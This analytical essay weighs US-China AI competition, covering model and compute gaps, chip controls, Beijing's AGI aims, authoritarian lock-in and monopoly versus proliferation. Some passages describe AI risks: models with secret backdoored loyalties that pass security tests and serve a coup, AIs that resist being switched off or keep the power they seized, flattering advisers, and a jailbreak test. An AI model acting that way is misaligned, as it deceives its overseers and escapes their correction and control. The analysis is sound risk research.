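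Estimates of the gap depend heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers can't see in advance. Applying that correction to Epoch's index would increase the lag from four months to nearly eight. The correction may be too large, because private testers sometimes reach Chinese models through outside hosting services, which can make the models perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on one narrow skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

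Judging by commercial use, the gap seems to matter less for ordinary work than it did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that caused alarm in January 2025, but that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

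Most of these readings put China three to eight months behind in mid-2026. That is close to the six-month lead in the example of countries A and B, where the lead became enormous only because A's research sped up tenfold. Whether the real lead would grow the same way depends largely on compute.

### The gap in compute

A model's score shows what a laboratory has built, by whatever means. Compute limits what it can do next, including how many experiments and how many copies of a model it can run. A modest stock of chips can be enough to train one good model, especially after someone else has shown that it is possible. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but Moonshot would still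 have used less compute even if that estimate were considerably wrong.

Clever design explains part of this. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described several methods Chinese laboratories use to save compute. One is to activate only some of a model's parameters for each word or fragment of text. DeepSeek also found a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to one another using less compute, and Z.ai adopted it.

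These savings also help the United States, because American laboratories can use any efficient method that a Chinese laboratory publishes, and they have more chips to run it on.

Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire took the performance of each company's chips from its published roadmap and multiplied it by the number of chips he expected the company to make. He explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that a company can combine many weaker chips, up to a point, so total computing power matters more than the quality of any one chip.

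Anthropic does not mention that 4 and 2 per cent were McGuire's figures for an "aggressive" case, in which Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025. His central case was lower. Epoch AI later made a separate estimate based on how much memory Huawei could get for its chips.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
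|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026 |

Epoch's central estimate for 2025 equals the number McGuire considered aggressive, so his central estimate now looks too low. The 4 per cent that Anthropic cites for 2026 is about right on Epoch's figures, and the top of Epoch's range is only 6 per cent.

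Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

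SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's factories. It calculates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, needs memory to be useful. McGuire reports another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked memory. This shortage makes the two views closer than they first appear.

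Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also differs from comparing China with the United States, because Nvidia sells chips to many countries, Google and Amazon make their own, and Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as Huawei's. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. That is a large advantage, but less than half the 25 to 1 ratio between Nvidia and Huawei. Raw computing power also matters less for some uses. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can write an answer, and Epoch finds that Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

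### Ways around the chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. McGuire considers the controls essential because he thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else AI needs, including talent, data and electricity. Chinese companies have still found several ways to use American technology.

Some of China's chip supply is smuggled in. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so that sum would buy about 62,500 chips. If each were as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would provide more than a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's output that year. The true figure is probably lower, because servers contain other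 expensive parts and the chips may have been older. Still, a few operations of this size could add noticeably to China's supply.

Renting chips abroad is simpler, and for years it was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had warned of such "leakage" in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The restrictions on remote access that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 may prevent some of this use, depending on which chips they cover and how well foreign data centres check their customers.

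Licensed sales could change the balance faster than smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip then permitted. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. But sales on that scale had not happened when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

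Distillation narrows the gap between Chinese and American models without giving China more chips. Anthropic says Chinese companies depend on it and use thousands of accounts under false names to collect American models' answers. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door". Jeffrey Ding objects in ChinAI that Anthropic's broad language could lead to rules that also hurt American developers, and that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims of pirating books is poorly placed to make the accusation. Neither objection shows that the copying is unimportant, but Anthropic's paper doesn't estimate how many months China would fall behind without it.

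Critics also disagree with Anthropic about the overall effect of the controls. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. They could plausibly have done both. The compute-saving designs in Chan's testimony are what one would expect from laboratories short of chips, and McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

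### What Beijing wants from AGI

Chinese policy documents mention AGI, but scholars disagree about what the term means in them. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal of developing AGI from a Politburo session in 2018, through local programmes that began in 2020, to the AI+ plan of August 2025. In that plan the State Council, China's cabinet, included AGI-linked targets in its programme for modernising the country. By this account, Beijing wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI in the economy, and expects each to help the other.

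High Capacity, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reads less into the same vocabulary. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and official texts use it almost interchangeably with "AI". For example, the city of Beijing's measures to promote AGI support computing infrastructure, data, models and applications, but don't mention a radical transformation of society. Always translating the phrase as "AGI" would make what may be ordinary industrial policy look like a national AGI programme.

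In a study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never do so.

Some Chinese companies are much more explicit than the government about pursuing AGI. High Capacity reports that many of the country's leading AI executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk about it openly and often. Xi met Liang in 2025, which shows that the government takes DeepSeek seriously, but not that it shares Liang's aim. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* accepts that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models but distinguishes this from the American race to AGI.

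People in China also disagree about how to reach AGI. Supporters of "embodied AI", which the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions, doubt that ever larger language models will get there. According to an article in American Affairs, they expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. The article suggests that the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, much as Ding does. A government with this view would care more about how many factories used AI than about who had the best model.

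Low Chinese spending on AI data centres is hard to interpret because it could mean either that Beijing isn't racing or that Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill more of them. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on these data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the gap to the chip shortage.

How China responds when it can buy chips is therefore better evidence. A government that thought a few months would decide the balance of power would want every American chip it could get, even if that hurt Huawei. China instead blocked imports of Nvidia's H20. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a ploy to get permission for better chips. The United States then gave permission for the H200, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market still fell to zero. This suggests that Beijing cares more about having its own chip industry than about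 speed, although we can't tell from the market share alone whether Chinese or American officials held up the sales.

### Where the idea of a race came from

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that US-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race with China for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument and its further claim that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. An article in The Wire China states that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI."

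Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the history from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, later a co-author of the MAIM proposal, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

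The history is good evidence that American companies promoted the idea and that some profited from it. It is weaker evidence that the idea is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. The story also starts with a Chinese plan, though that plan set a goal for AI in general, not AGI.

The idea of a race came from government as well as companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has military uses. *Transformer* itself describes Biden's advisers as increasingly convinced that AGI was close and that whoever got it first would keep the advantage. Axios reporters found in 2025 that every private conversation with his senior team came back to China. These officials seem to have believed in the race, which gave companies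 a powerful argument. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

People who fear a Chinese bid for AGI can reply that a government would not announce a secret programme. Chinese companies answer to the Communist Party, and Anthropic says the army already buys their models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Amadori and colleagues cite two further signs that Beijing sees AI as strategic: a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

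The reply weakens any argument that rests on what Chinese leaders say in public. But it doesn't show that a secret programme exists, and military use of today's models is different from a race to AGI, since an army can want better drones without expecting superintelligence. If silence counts as evidence of a secret race and speeches count as evidence of an open one, nothing China says could count against the claim that it is racing.

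### What a Chinese race would look like

Statements are poor evidence of whether China is racing. The strongest evidence would be decisions by Beijing to sacrifice something else it values, such as Huawei's growth.

Unrestricted buying of American chips would be one sign that China is racing. Pooling those chips in a single project would be another. McGuire imagines four companies splitting three million H200s equally. Each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. If the state instead gave all three million to one project, it would be giving up competition among its companies for speed. Outsiders might notice the construction and electricity use even if nobody announced the project.

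How China uses the chips would be even more informative, but it is harder to see. A country that was racing would give more of them to training and AI research and fewer to ordinary customers. About half of the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 are designed to run models rather than train them, which fits a country that wants to spread AI through its economy. But Epoch thinks Huawei chose the design because it lacked better memory, so this too may reflect shortage more than intention.

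Secrecy is a more doubtful sign. Leading laboratories might stop publishing their methods and giving away their models because the state had taken over their work, or because they wanted to make money. Anthropic notes that investors have begun to worry about how companies that give models away will make money. A commercial explanation would be much less convincing if the laboratories also stopped selling their best models.

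American policy affects how visible Chinese AI development is. When Alibaba trains a model in South-East Asia, the owner of the data centre and perhaps the local government can see how much compute it uses. If the new restrictions push that work into China, Chinese laboratories will probably have fewer chips, but the United States will know less about how they use them.

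## Whether an authoritarian holder would be worse, and harder to remove

China catching up would matter much less if it were likely to use superintelligence roughly as the United States would. People who expect China to use it differently usually point to how the Communist Party treats its own citizens, and they fear that superintelligence would make this treatment permanent. Their evidence comes from the history of dictatorships and from China's current surveillance systems, neither of which involves anything close to superintelligence.

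### The people who can refuse

A dictator who wants protesters shot needs soldiers to shoot them, officers to pass on the order and officials to keep lists of names, and any of these people might refuse, stall or change sides. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

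An officer's refusal to obey doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters, but the Communist Party found other commanders who would obey. Still, a ruler who depends on armed men has to pay them, share power with them and worry about what they are thinking.

Anthropic argues that this dependence on human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. A government that wanted to watch a million people around the clock, with one watcher on duty for every ten people, would need 300,000 employees across three shifts. Many of them would have friends among the people they watched. AI could watch continuously without such ties, and robots could eventually make the arrests.

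Anthropic's present-day example is Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. But people still staff the police stations and carry out the detentions. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that AI lets each enforcer control more people, but only weak evidence that a state could do without enforcers.

### How autocracies end

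Most dictators who are forced out are removed by members of their own regime. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings only 32. Many of those coups replaced one dictator with another, so the figures are better evidence of how rulers fall than of how dictatorships end.

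ASI could make a coup by generals very difficult. It could watch every officer for signs of a plot, and a ruler with robot soldiers would need fewer officers. But somebody has to administer the system, and an engineer with the right access might be more dangerous than a general, because he could take over the whole army without recruiting anyone. The ruler could split access among several people, but he would then depend on them much as earlier rulers depended on their generals.

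Popular revolt would probably become much harder. Protesters usually win by persuading armed men not to fire, or by halting the economy with strikes. Neither would work well against a government whose robots did both the policing and the factory work.

Factory robots would also protect a regime against economic failure. A government that could get nearly all its income from AI could survive mismanagement that would bankrupt an ordinary state. It would have much less reason to educate its citizens and leave them some freedom, because it would depend less on their productivity.

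Military defeat ended Nazi Germany and several other dictatorships, but nuclear weapons already make the Chinese government unlikely to fall that way. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the remaining threat. More importantly, it would leave no other country strong enough to help an opposition or offer a visible alternative.

Succession is the hardest problem for a ruler to solve. It is central to *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarian regimes, dictatorships that try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived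 or whether this was just luck.

Caplan argues that a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it if it is to last. But it has to expose those same people to foreign ideas to keep up with freer countries, and those ideas may destroy their belief. He therefore fears any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to keep up with.

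An authoritarian state with a monopoly on ASI could use AI scientists to keep its technology ahead without anyone studying abroad, and its decisive advantage could put the whole world under one government. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he saw a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He described the figure as a guess and did not have an ASI monopoly in mind, so it is useful mainly as a sign that he took the possibility seriously before modern AI existed.

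The Chinese case also shows that a regime can improve without ending. The Communist Party survived Mao's death, but hundreds of millions of people had much better lives under his successors. A dictatorship that could no longer change course would therefore be worse than one that could, even if neither was ever overthrown.

### Goals that outlast a ruler

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make such permanence technically possible. They think an institution run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

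Human institutions drift because their members die and each generation understands the founders a little differently. An AI's goals would be digital information, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose each digit in a stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each year. If the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and goes with the majority, an error survives only if the same digit is corrupted in two copies in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for each digit.

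Goals can be copied perfectly and still be unclear in new circumstances. A ruler's instruction to preserve "social stability", for example, might have no obvious application to people living on Mars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the institution could also keep an unaltered copy of an AI that understood what the founders wanted, and put each new question to it.

The institution would also need enough power to defend itself against everyone else, and its makers would need to know how to give AI the goals they intended. If they got the goals slightly wrong, they would lock in the mistake. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that power could stay concentrated forever if defence became permanently easier than attack, for example between distant star systems.

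A democracy could also use this technology to entrench a bill of rights, or one generation's prejudices. But a single ruler can decide alone to make his wishes permanent, while a democratic government would normally have to get the decision past courts, voters and an opposition that expects to win a future election.

### Evidence from China's cameras

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy keep control comes from economists studying Chinese facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of local unrest with records of what local police bought and what software Chinese AI firms produced. The purchasing records covered six years, according to Laursen in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

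Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and purchases rose much more in the quarter after an episode than just before it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests that they meant to use the software and not just to show their superiors that they had acted.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI than elsewhere. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect differences between richer and poorer places.

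Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI replaces enforcers, but the study did not measure whether the remaining officers were less able to refuse an order.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance AI abroad. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same economists collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly by searching company websites and news reports and then checking each deal by hand. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215. The buyers differed more than the totals:

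| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Weak democracies and autocracies were especially likely to buy the technology from China in years of unrest. Their purchases of other advanced technology from China did not rise in the same way, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. The imports also coincided with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't prove the technology caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time. American companies might also keep quiet about sales to dictators, but leaving out American exports gave very similar results.

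These studies support the claim that AI already helps autocracies modestly. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI yet. Extrapolating from these results to ASI is a very large step, because facial recognition can identify protesters but an officer still has to arrest them, and the fear about ASI is what happens when no officer is needed. Fewer protests in one district over a few months also don't show that a government will survive for decades. People who have stopped protesting may be just as angry, and without protests the government may have lost its best way of finding that out.

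### What a dictator doesn't know

RAND researchers suggest that truthful AGI advisers could solve the dictator's dilemma, but a ruler would first have to want them. If officials reward an AI in training for agreeing with the party, it may learn to flatter the ruler much more persuasively than human advisers do.

Bad data would also be a problem. If every province overstates its harvest by 20 per cent, an AI that relies on provincial reports will plan for food that doesn't exist. A superintelligence could check the reports against satellite images. Public opinion would be harder to measure, because people who know that an AI reads all their messages will learn what not to write. The AI might still infer their views from small changes in behaviour, but nobody knows how well that would work on people trying to hide them.

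Misinformation makes a dictatorship less competent, but not necessarily shorter-lived or less dangerous. A badly informed ruler with ASI might start a war he would otherwise have avoided, or fail to notice that his AI had stopped obeying him.

People can also easily overestimate how much autocracy holds a country back. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, describes how scholars and officials insisted China could only copy other countries' technology, then forgot they had said so when it began to innovate. In Hendrix's *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026), she compares this to the 1950s, when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles assumed Japan would never make anything Americans wanted to buy.

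Lind attributes China's success to "smart authoritarianism", a strategy of keeping political control while limiting the economic damage that repression does. Such a government relies on milder methods than constant, intense repression and sets up its own versions of institutions associated with free societies, such as parliaments and courts. She draws on research finding that these institutions can help authoritarian leaders stay in power.

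The AI-tocracy study fits her account because it shows repression funding innovation instead of preventing it. When a facial-recognition company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting.

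Smart authoritarianism gives citizens some protection, because the government needs skilled people and must avoid driving them away or frightening them into silence. ASI could end that need by doing the research itself, which would let a ruler return to harsher methods without falling behind economically. An autocracy might therefore follow Lind's strategy until it has superintelligence and then abandon it.

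### Seizing power in a democracy

Democracies depend on people who can refuse orders too. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to announce it and soldiers to deal with the crowds. In *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), researchers at Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy without that cooperation. They describe three ways it could happen:

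- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, until nobody is left who could refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its models to serve him while appearing to serve their users. Military robots running on those models could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. If the models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
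- **Exclusive access.** A few company executives or officials have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They use it to gather power until they can take over.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies adopt rules that stop models from helping with a coup, audit for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has sole use of them. They recommend that governments limit official uses of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, whoever planted a backdoor in one company's models would control only a third of the army, and the other two-thirds could resist.

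These measures are sensible, but several depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. A president can appoint a friendly regulator or pressure suppliers, as the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. A race with China would make the problem worse. A secret national project to win it would put the most powerful AI in the hands of a few officials and executives and give them a reason to keep outside auditors away.

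A coup of this kind could also lead to the plotters losing control of the AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power it had seized.

### Repression at home and conquest abroad

A government that represses its own people won't necessarily try to conquer others. Albania under Enver Hoxha was one of the most repressive countries in Europe and invaded nobody. Britain held competitive elections at home while it ruled hundreds of millions of colonial subjects who couldn't vote in them. China's treatment of Uyghurs is therefore good evidence of how it might use ASI in territory it already controls, but much weaker evidence of what it would do to Brazil or France.

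China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it threatens to take Taiwan by force and has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. These aims are limited. With a decisive strategic advantage, either China or the United States might adopt larger ones, since it could conquer other countries with far smaller losses.

Authoritarian rule makes some wars easier to start. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran and then Kuwait without having to persuade a parliament or face voters. Robot soldiers would narrow this difference, because a democratic government that could fight without losing its own citizens would face less opposition at home.

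Caplan's dilemma suggests a more specific reason for a dictatorship to act against other countries. If free countries tempt its citizens with a different way of life, it may see those countries as a threat. ASI would give the government the power to remove these foreign alternatives, but ASI surveillance would also make them less dangerous, since citizens who admired them could do nothing about it.

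Authoritarian rule can spread without conquest. Governments have chosen to buy Chinese surveillance systems, and a China with ASI could offer any friendly dictator much better tools for staying in power, which would leave the dictator's citizens worse off.

### Would American control be better?

Some people who dislike the Chinese government still think a Chinese victory would be little worse than an American one. If the United States won, whoever held power there when ASI arrived would command it, and politicians who reach the top tend to want power badly. Even if American democracy survived, about 96 per cent of humanity would have no vote in it. A citizen of Nigeria or Indonesia might reasonably see both countries as foreign powers that don't answer to him.

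The risk of losing control of the AI narrows the difference further. The Chinese Communist Party might even be more careful than American companies. It has spent decades preventing anyone else from gaining power in China, and an AI that could outwit it would threaten its rule more than any previous rival.

Some evidence counts against this hope. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Both organisations have an interest in the comparison, and the test measured how well models resist misuse by their users, not how carefully a state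 would handle ASI.

China and the United States would start from different positions, which is the best reply to the claim that they would be much the same as holders of ASI. China's leaders would not need a coup to use ASI against their citizens, because no court, newspaper or election could stop them now. Anyone who wanted to do the same in the United States would first have to defeat institutions that still have some power, and would risk prison if the attempt failed. Those institutions may not hold, but they give Americans a chance to correct a mistake, and Chinese citizens have no such chance.

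The value of that chance depends on how likely it is to last. Suppose someone values a future under accountable government at 100, a permanent dictatorship at 20 and loss of control of the AI at 0. These numbers and the probabilities below are invented. Suppose also that the AI stays under control, and that accountable government has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an American monopoly but only a 10 per cent chance of emerging from a Chinese one. American control is then worth 84 and Chinese control 28. If the American figure is only 40 per cent, American control is worth 52, and the gap shrinks from 56 points to 24. A 50 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, whoever builds it, would halve either gap.

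On these assumptions, an American monopoly is still better than a Chinese one, but weaker safeguards against a coup at home would remove more than half of its advantage. An American government that dismantled those safeguards to win faster would therefore lose much of the benefit of winning.

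## Monopoly compared with proliferation

If several governments had superintelligence, none of them could easily dictate to the rest, and it would matter less whether the United States or China got it first. But more governments could then start a war with it, lose control of it or let it be stolen. Whether proliferation is better than monopoly depends on how far the technology spreads and who gets it.

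Under a monopoly, one state could use superintelligence to rule or destroy the others, and nobody could stop it. Proliferation poses two different dangers. Superintelligence could spread among states, which have cities to lose and leaders who want to stay alive, so other states can threaten them. Dangerous AI could also spread to groups and individuals, some of whom may not care whether they survive, and nobody may know who they are.

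To carry out a mass-casualty attack, a terrorist group might only need a weapon design produced by someone else's system, or a model much weaker than a superintelligence that could guide it through the work. One state could therefore have a monopoly on superintelligence while thousands of people had AI that could help them kill on a large scale.

### How analysts weigh the two dangers

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a framework that covers both monopoly and proliferation, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is an alternative history of "easy nukes", in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists can't keep the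 method secret for long, and governments can't eliminate the materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens then destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether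 the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, disaster comes from the spread of nuclear weapons to individuals. For states, he imagines a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed. Fear alone could then lead a leader with ordinary motives to attack. Changing the attitudes of a few governments could make that world much safer, and Bostrom notes that the danger would be very different between countries with relations like those of Finland and Sweden. He has much less hope of changing the attitudes of the individuals who would use such weapons, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". With some weapons, one willing user anywhere on Earth might be enough to cause disaster, so he guesses that halving this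 group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom proposes two general remedies, which are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction and global governance strong enough to restrain states. A monopoly could supply the second. He writes that, as far as this hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would suffice. The argument does not require that superpower to be a democracy. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, but he warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a bad ideology that captured it might end political progress for good.

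At RAND, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee about five problems that he and Joel Predd had identified:

- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables its enemy's ability to strike back.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best.
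- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon.
- **Artificial entities:** an AGI might act on its own and resist attempts to switch it off.
- **Instability:** states might start a war because of what they believe about a rival's AGI, even if they are wrong.

Mitre does not rank the five problems. The wonder weapon is the closest to a monopoly, and empowered nonexperts are the clearest case of spread to individuals. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarizes a later talk by Mitre, adds his warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that keeps its AGI from nonexperts may convince a rival that it is hiding a wonder weapon.

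Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use the threat of sabotage (MAIM) to restrain great powers, and nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Under their nonproliferation policy, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect trained models from theft, and AI services would refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. Rival powers can share the goal of nonproliferation because a terrorist with a pathogen threatens both of them.

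Participants in a study by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise listed the faster spread of weapons of mass destruction as a risk, along with destabilising military uses and loss of control. They expected these risks to grow as AI became more capable and autonomous, rather than appear at a single milestone. None of these analysts says whether monopoly or proliferation is worse.

### Five tests

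The table compares the dangers on five points. The entries are judgements, and several would change if AI turned out to favour defenders.

| Test | Monopoly by one state | Spread among states | Spread to groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Requires a large lead that lasts | Likely if rivals can copy or steal the technology | Likely once capable models are cheap or open |
| Worst case | Permanent world tyranny | War between states with new weapons of mass destruction | A pathogen that kills billions |
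| Speed | Possibly months, in an intelligence explosion | Years of rivalry, then perhaps a very short war | Access widens over years, but an attack may come without warning |
| Reversibility | Poor, because nobody outside could remove the holder | Moderate, because states can disarm but not forget | Poor for the technology, better for the damage |
| Deterrence | Fails against a holder that can block retaliation | Works if states can retaliate and know whom to blame | Fails against people willing to die |

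On present evidence, proliferation is more likely than monopoly, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A lasting monopoly would require that gap to widen, either because AI began to improve itself very quickly or because governments controlled AI far more tightly.

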